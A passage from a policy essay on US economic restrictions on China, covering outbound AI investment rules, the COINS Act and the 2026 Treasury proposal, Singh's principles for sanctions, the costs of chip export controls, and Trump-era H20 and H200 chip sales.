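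However, the fund could buy shares in the company with the largest model if they were listed on a stock exchange and gave it no more than an ordinary minority shareholder's rights. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) lists other exceptions. Someone who puts $2 million or less into an investment fund as a passive partner is exempt, as are employees who receive shares as pay and certain transfers between an American parent company and its foreign subsidiary. The exceptions for passive investors follow from the concern with know-how, because a person who buys shares on an exchange rarely introduces the company to engineers.

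### The case against the restrictions

The Wire China called the 2023 order "largely inconsequential" because of its narrow scope. Chorzempa's doubt was more basic. He thought Chinese companies could easily replace American capital, and he had seen no rigorous argument that American venture capitalists gave them a large advantage in know-how. A Chinese investor who had spent years at an American firm might do just as well. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, replied that the most sought-after Chinese companies kept taking American money, which suggested they valued something about it. They may also have taken it because the Americans offered a good price.

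The US Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). So few notifications could mean that there was little American investment left to restrict, or that the rules had deterred investors. Officials said in August 2023 that some funds had already begun to change course because they expected restrictions. If so, the policy affected investment in ways that the number of notifications doesn't measure.

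Restrictions can also deprive the government of information. Investors learn what Chinese companies are working on, and Benson warned that Washington would know less as those investors withdrew. The notification requirement recovers some of this information, but only for deals the rule still permits, so the government loses this source on the companies that worry it most.

Patrick McHenry, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, objected to the government's new power over private capital. He preferred sanctions on named Chinese companies to rules for whole sectors, and suggested that Congress refuse to fund the programme. In a letter to Yellen, McHenry (2023) warned that CFIUS could become a committee on foreign investment "in the United States and China". He noted that China had run a current account surplus of $417.5 billion the year before. Officials accepted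 that China had plenty of capital, and gave this as a reason for restricting private stakes that carry know-how while exempting share purchases.

According to Chorzempa, McHenry also thought the policy might protect China. The United States keeps Chinese investors off the boards of sensitive American companies because they might learn secrets, and an American on the board of a Chinese AI company might learn some too. This is a good argument when the Chinese company is ahead, but a company that is behind probably has more to gain from the American than the American has from it.

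Some of the order's critics in Congress were reassured that its final version was narrow. But Eric Sayers, a consultant who had been on the staff of the US Indo-Pacific Command, told Bade that he expected the restrictions to grow through executive and legislative action.

The lack of allied restrictions is a more practical weakness. Kilcrease (2024), in *U.S. Economic Security Strategy, Authorities, and Bureaucratic Capacity*, told a Senate committee that measures one country takes alone lose their effect. When the United States restricted exports of satellite technology and Europe did not, European companies helped China advance, and American companies lost sales for very little benefit. She also said that acting alone is sometimes necessary to get allies to move, and most of them were waiting for the United States to restrict investment first. Still, the problem looks harder for investment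 than it was for chipmaking machines, because the administration mainly had to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the machines, while venture capital can come from any rich country.

### The COINS Act and the 2026 proposal

Congress had also been moving to regulate outbound investment. In July 2023, two weeks before Biden's order, 91 senators voted for a measure from Cornyn and the Democrat Bob Casey that would have required notification of investments without banning any. Congress went further on 18 December 2025, when it passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, as part of the annual defence bill.

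The act writes the programme into law for seven years, so it no longer depends on a president renewing an emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service, it adds high-performance computing, supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the three original sectors, and adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the list of countries. It also covers companies under Chinese "direction or control", even if they are less than half Chinese-owned. The act leaves many of the details to the Treasury, which had 450 days to write new regulations.

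The Treasury proposed the new rules on 22 October 2026, and they go well beyond the act's list. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that they would ban covered investments in a Chinese company that develops any AI system. (The Treasury wrote "super intelligence system", using the Trump administration's term for AI.) The fund in the example above could not buy into any of the three chatbot companies. Biotechnology, which Biden's officials had dropped from the draft order by early 2023, would become a banned sector that includes much of drug development.

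The Treasury dropped computing thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for a single threshold to identify the advanced models, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026). A developer that finds a way to train a strong model with less computing can stay below any fixed threshold. A flat ban avoids that problem, but it restricts a small civilian chatbot as much as a military system. The definition also covers industrial robots, drones and driverless cars that run on an AI model.

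Another change in the proposal would count a company as Chinese if its main business activities are in China, wherever it has its headquarters. This responds to the case of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved its legal home to Singapore. The Treasury struggled to justify reviewing an investment in Manus by Benchmark Capital, an American venture capital firm.

The proposal would keep the exception for ordinary stock purchases and apply only to investments above $50,000, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026). The restrictions have grown, as Sayers predicted, under a president of the other party. They still fall short of general capital controls, since Americans can buy shares in listed Chinese companies and invest privately in most of the Chinese economy.

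The proposal was still open for public comment in early December 2026, with a deadline of 7 December. The act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. Until new regulations take effect, investors must follow the 2024 rule and its computing thresholds.

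## Weighing economic cost against security, before and after January 2025

On 16 January 2025, four days before the administration ended, Singh gave a speech at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, about when an economic restriction is worth its cost. The council published the text as *The world needs a common vision for the responsible use of economic statecraft tools* (2025). The number of people and organisations under sanctions worldwide had grown about tenfold since 2000, and Singh saw a "growing policy reflex" to respond to trouble abroad with a sanction, a tariff, an export control or an investment restriction. He argued that if other countries come to see American restrictions as arbitrary, they will find ways to depend less on the United States, and the restrictions will become less effective.

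He proposed five principles:

1. Governments should use sanctions sparingly and for a clear, achievable aim, which they define beforehand and review afterwards.
2. The force of a measure should match its expected impact, its spillovers and the uncertainty about both.
3. Officials should work out at the start how the measure will affect the target's decisions, which takes political intelligence as well as economics.
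4. They should coordinate as fully as possible with allies, and with the companies, regulators and central banks that put the measure into practice.
5. They should be ready to tighten, loosen or redesign a measure when conditions change or the target reacts.

Singh said these principles had "animated" the Russia sanctions and the logic of "small yard and high fence" for export controls and investment restrictions. He added that officials had applied them informally, often in ways that never became public. That makes his claim hard to check, and he was out of government when BIS issued the October 2022 rule. But enough is known about the rule to compare it roughly with the principles.

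### The October 2022 rule and the five principles

The rule had the fairly clear military purpose of keeping advanced computing power away from Chinese weapons programmes. Sullivan's wish for "as large of a lead as possible" was much vaguer and set no stopping point. Singh also wanted the targets of sanctions to know which behaviour had brought the penalty, so that they could seek relief by changing it. The rule applied to a whole country, so a civilian company in Shanghai could not avoid it by changing its behaviour.

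The rule's design was reasonably careful in matching force to impact. Its numerical limits excluded most chips, and BIS gave some relief to foreign-owned factories in China. The analysis behind it is more doubtful, because BIS skipped the usual study of effects on small businesses. In the discussion after his speech, transcribed in the Atlantic Council's *Daleep Singh outlines five principles*, Singh praised the economists at the State Department and the Treasury but said the government still could not model a long exchange of sanctions, export controls and tariffs with another major power. If it lacked such models in January 2025, it presumably lacked them in 2022.

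NSC staff and Treasury officials did argue about China's likely decisions in their dispute over self-sufficiency. Under Singh's principle, officials should have this kind of argument, although following the principle cannot guarantee that the winning side is right.

Coordination was the weakest point. The United States acted before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to anything, and companies could comment only after the rule was published. Estevez defended going first as a "down payment", and the two allies did follow within four months. Going first could arguably still fit Singh's wording, "maximally coordinated", since waiting might have produced no agreement at all.

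BIS adjusted quickly, closing the A800 gap after a year and planning to update the limits regularly. Singh wanted a way to "ratchet higher or lower", but Biden's officials tightened the restrictions on China at each major revision.

Singh explained his reasoning about Russian oil much more fully. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it was the world's third-largest supplier of oil and gas, and supplies were tight. Cutting off its exports might have raised prices so far that Putin earned more by selling less, while poor countries paid more for fuel and food. So the United States and its allies tried to cap the price Russia received and keep the oil flowing. By January 2025, forecasters expected a surplus, and American inflation had fallen by two-thirds from its peak. The administration then imposed sanctions on two of Russia's four largest oil producers and 183 ships.

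Singh described the short-term goal as the highest cost to Putin "subject to an acceptable amount of spillovers". This worked as a decision rule because officials knew what had to change before they could go further, and they did so when it changed. The public accounts of the chip controls include no comparable limit on acceptable lost revenue or retaliation.

### What the controls cost

China, including Hong Kong, accounted for about 21 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2023, and about 13 percent two years later. But the AI boom increased Nvidia's total revenue almost fivefold over those two years, so its sales to China roughly tripled, from about $5.8 billion to $17 billion. The controls may still have cost Nvidia a great deal, because without them China would probably have bought many more of its best chips during the boom, though it is impossible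 to tell from the company's accounts how many.

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, covers a wider group of companies, American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock market value, and their profits, bank borrowing and employment fell. They also dropped some Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the economists found no evidence that the trade moved to the United States or to friendly countries. The study covers more than the October 2022 rule, so the $130 billion loss cannot be attributed to that rule alone. The findings suggest that the damage from a control can spread beyond the sales it forbids.

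China also retaliated. In August 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS announced its restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of both metals and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it required export licences for seven rare earths. Manufacturers need rare earths for the magnets in cars, drones and missiles, and China processes over 90 percent of the world's supply.

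Singh had anticipated part of this in his speech, warning that China could exploit its dominance in goods such as batteries, drug ingredients and older chips. He did not list rare earths, but in the discussion afterwards he suggested a national reserve of critical minerals. He also said that China's economy was ten times the size of Russia's and that no "knockout blow" was available without enormous spillovers, which Western democracies might find unacceptable.

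### Changing a decision or denying a capability

Singh's principles suit sanctions meant to change decisions in the target country. He said that a measure's success depends on how its costs influence the decisions of key people there. A chip control can work without influencing anyone's decisions, for example by preventing a Chinese military laboratory from getting enough chips to train a model.

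The speech allows for denial, since Singh included degrading a target's capabilities among the legitimate aims, but his tests then have to be applied differently. He listed the target's ability to find substitutes as one thing to assess. For a chip control it is probably the most important, because whether denial is achievable depends mainly on how long China needs to make or buy an equivalent chip. A ten-year delay could justify heavy costs, but an eighteen-month delay is worth much less unless AI changes so quickly that eighteen months decides the contest, as some of Biden's officials thought it might.

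The distinction also affects whether a government should bargain over a restriction, a choice Trump's administration faced in 2025. Lifting a restriction meant to change China's behaviour is a success if China offers a good enough concession in return. But if the restriction is meant to keep computing power from the Chinese army, a concession on some other subject does not make up for letting China have the chips.

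### The post under Trump

Nels Nordquist, a former congressional aide, became the NEC's deputy director for international economics in Trump's second term. He was also the G7 and G20 sherpa and had a key role in overseeing sanctions policy, as Shalal (2025) reported for Reuters. An undated staff directory, McLarty Associates' *Trump Administration Economic Agency Decision Makers*, also lists him as head of the NSC's international economics staff. It gives his title as deputy assistant to the president and does not call him a deputy national security adviser. Nordquist therefore did the work of a joint deputy, whether or not he had the full title.

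There is no sign that he ran chip policy. The directory lists the NSC's senior post for emerging technology as vacant and places an official for technology competition with China in the Asia directorate. It lists David Sacks, the White House's "AI and crypto czar", under a separate office.

Later in 2025, five sources told Reuters that Nordquist was leaving to become deputy head of the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency in Geneva. One of them said the White House did not plan to replace him at the NEC. The timing was awkward because the United States was about to take over the G20 presidency and the Treasury had also left its main G20 job empty. Mark Sobel, a former senior Treasury official, told Reuters that a country needs people in both jobs to organise a summit.

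In April 2026 the ILO appointed Sheng Li, a Labor Department official, to the Geneva job instead of Nordquist. Two diplomats said Nordquist had withdrawn because of the long delays (Le Poidevin and Shalal, 2026, *International Labour Organization appoints US official as deputy head after months‑long delay*).

By then Emory Cox was the G20 sherpa. He chaired the first sherpa meeting of the American presidency in Washington on 15 and 16 December 2025, according to Palm Oil Magazine's *Back to Basics* (2026), which reprints an Indonesian government release. Cox cut the G20's work to four groups, on deregulation, energy, innovation and trade. He also said Trump would host the leaders at his Doral resort in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026.

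Cox had worked at the NEC in Trump's first term and then advised Senator Tommy Tuberville on economics, according to the Alabama Political Reporter (2025). McLarty Associates list him under both councils too, but as a special assistant to the president, one rank below Nordquist. He clearly took over the G20 work. It is less clear who took over sanctions and the rest of the portfolio, or whether the White House still has a joint deputy like the Biden-era one.

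### From refusing sales to charging for them

Trump's chip policy changed direction more than once in 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to stay within the October 2023 limits. In April 2025 the administration told the company that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, largely for stock it could no longer sell there. In July the administration said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales.

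In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, with the government taking 25 percent. This was a much bigger step, because the H200 scores about 15,800 on the BIS measure of processing power, more than three times the limit of 4,800 that had applied since October 2022. The BIS rule of 13 January 2026 replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. It required independent testing of the chips in the United States and capped a company's sales of a chip to China at half its American sales volume. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

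Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had defended the H20 sales by arguing that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure, saying that they had encouraged Chinese rivals and that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent. Yellen and Adeyemo had made a similar case inside the Biden administration in 2022 and lost, but charging for the sales was new under the Trump administration.

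Singh attacked the policy in *One Year of Trump's Economic Statecraft*, an interview that the newsletter Statecraft recorded the day after the H200 rule came out. He said the United States had moved from what could be called "containment" to "monetization", which he compared to a "tolled drawbridge" and called a "seismic error". He did not think Nvidia could keep its Chinese customers, and said the United States was "bridging a competitor". In 2022, he said, Beijing had ordered state-owned companies to get rid of American chips by 2027, and it wanted the H200 only until Huawei had something comparable, perhaps in late 2027.

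The order to state-owned companies is weaker evidence than Singh suggested, because many of China's largest AI developers are private. His argument about the bridge is stronger, because if Chinese companies want the H200 for lack of anything as good, selling it removes a constraint on them while Huawei tries to catch up. But if Huawei does have a comparable chip by late 2027, the date Singh gave, refusing to sell the H200 would have gained the United States only about two years.

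The interviewer thought the number of H200s was too small to erode much of the American lead in computing power, and that the outcome was probably a win compared with selling Blackwell chips in bulk. Singh had complained that China gave only some soybean purchases, renewed supplies of rare earths and a presidential trip to Beijing in return, but the interviewer pointed out that the rare earths were a big deal. Singh agreed, but said, "we're trading chips for rare earths". He thought Beijing believed it could tolerate more pain than Washington.

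The exchange fits Singh's warning a year earlier that a contest with China could impose costs the United States would not accept. It also makes his criticism harder to sustain, because American manufacturers needed the rare earths immediately, and a government that refused to sell chips would have had to find another concession or accept the shortage. Peter Harrell, Singh's former NSC colleague, gave Statecraft a broader explanation, that Trump had decided in the second half of 2025 that he wanted a détente with China and a more managed trading relationship.

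### A department of economic security

Singh thinks the government is badly organised for such decisions. In the January 2025 speech he said its tools and experts were spread across too many agencies, and noted that Japan had given economic security cabinet rank in 2021. A year later he told Statecraft that the United States needed a Department of Economic Security. Tariffs belong to the US Trade Representative, sanctions to the Treasury and the State Department, and export controls to Commerce, while an "alphabet soup" of other bodies handles loans and investment. Singh believes a single department could balance penalties against inducements. He also wants a public investment fund whose director would need Senate approval.

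He also proposes better analysis. He would like officials to rehearse economic conflicts as armed forces rehearse wars, and to produce ranges of outcomes, because he thinks single estimates would be almost useless. The current equipment is far from adequate for this. Singh said the Treasury's sanctions office was still using computer systems built in the 1970s.

Analysis may not be enough to stop governments from overusing restrictions, judging by Singh's own explanation of why they do it. At the Atlantic Council, he said that sanctions give leaders an option between going to war and issuing a statement. Leaders get the political benefit immediately, while the worst costs arrive years later. The president can usually impose a restriction alone but needs Congress to spend money. A country that holds back while its rivals do not also puts itself at a disadvantage. A good forecast would make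 the later costs more visible but leave the president's incentives largely unchanged.

A new department could also hide disagreement from the president. In 2022 the Treasury had a secretary to argue against the NSC staff, and Biden heard the dispute before he decided. If one secretary controlled both sanctions and investment, officials might settle such a dispute inside the department and send the president a single recommendation. The department would need something like the dissents that cabinet secretaries can attach to an NEC memorandum.

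The other guests on Statecraft shared Singh's wish for a more coherent policy but emphasized different changes. Arnab Datta of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted an independent institution for industrial policy, so that companies could trust a commitment to outlast the president who made it. Harrell thought the Biden administration had been too cautious legally, and that a future administration should take more risks and combine its tools. He also wanted Congress to oversee these powers and regularize some of them, as it had done for outbound investment a month earlier by passing the COINS Act, which left the Treasury in charge.
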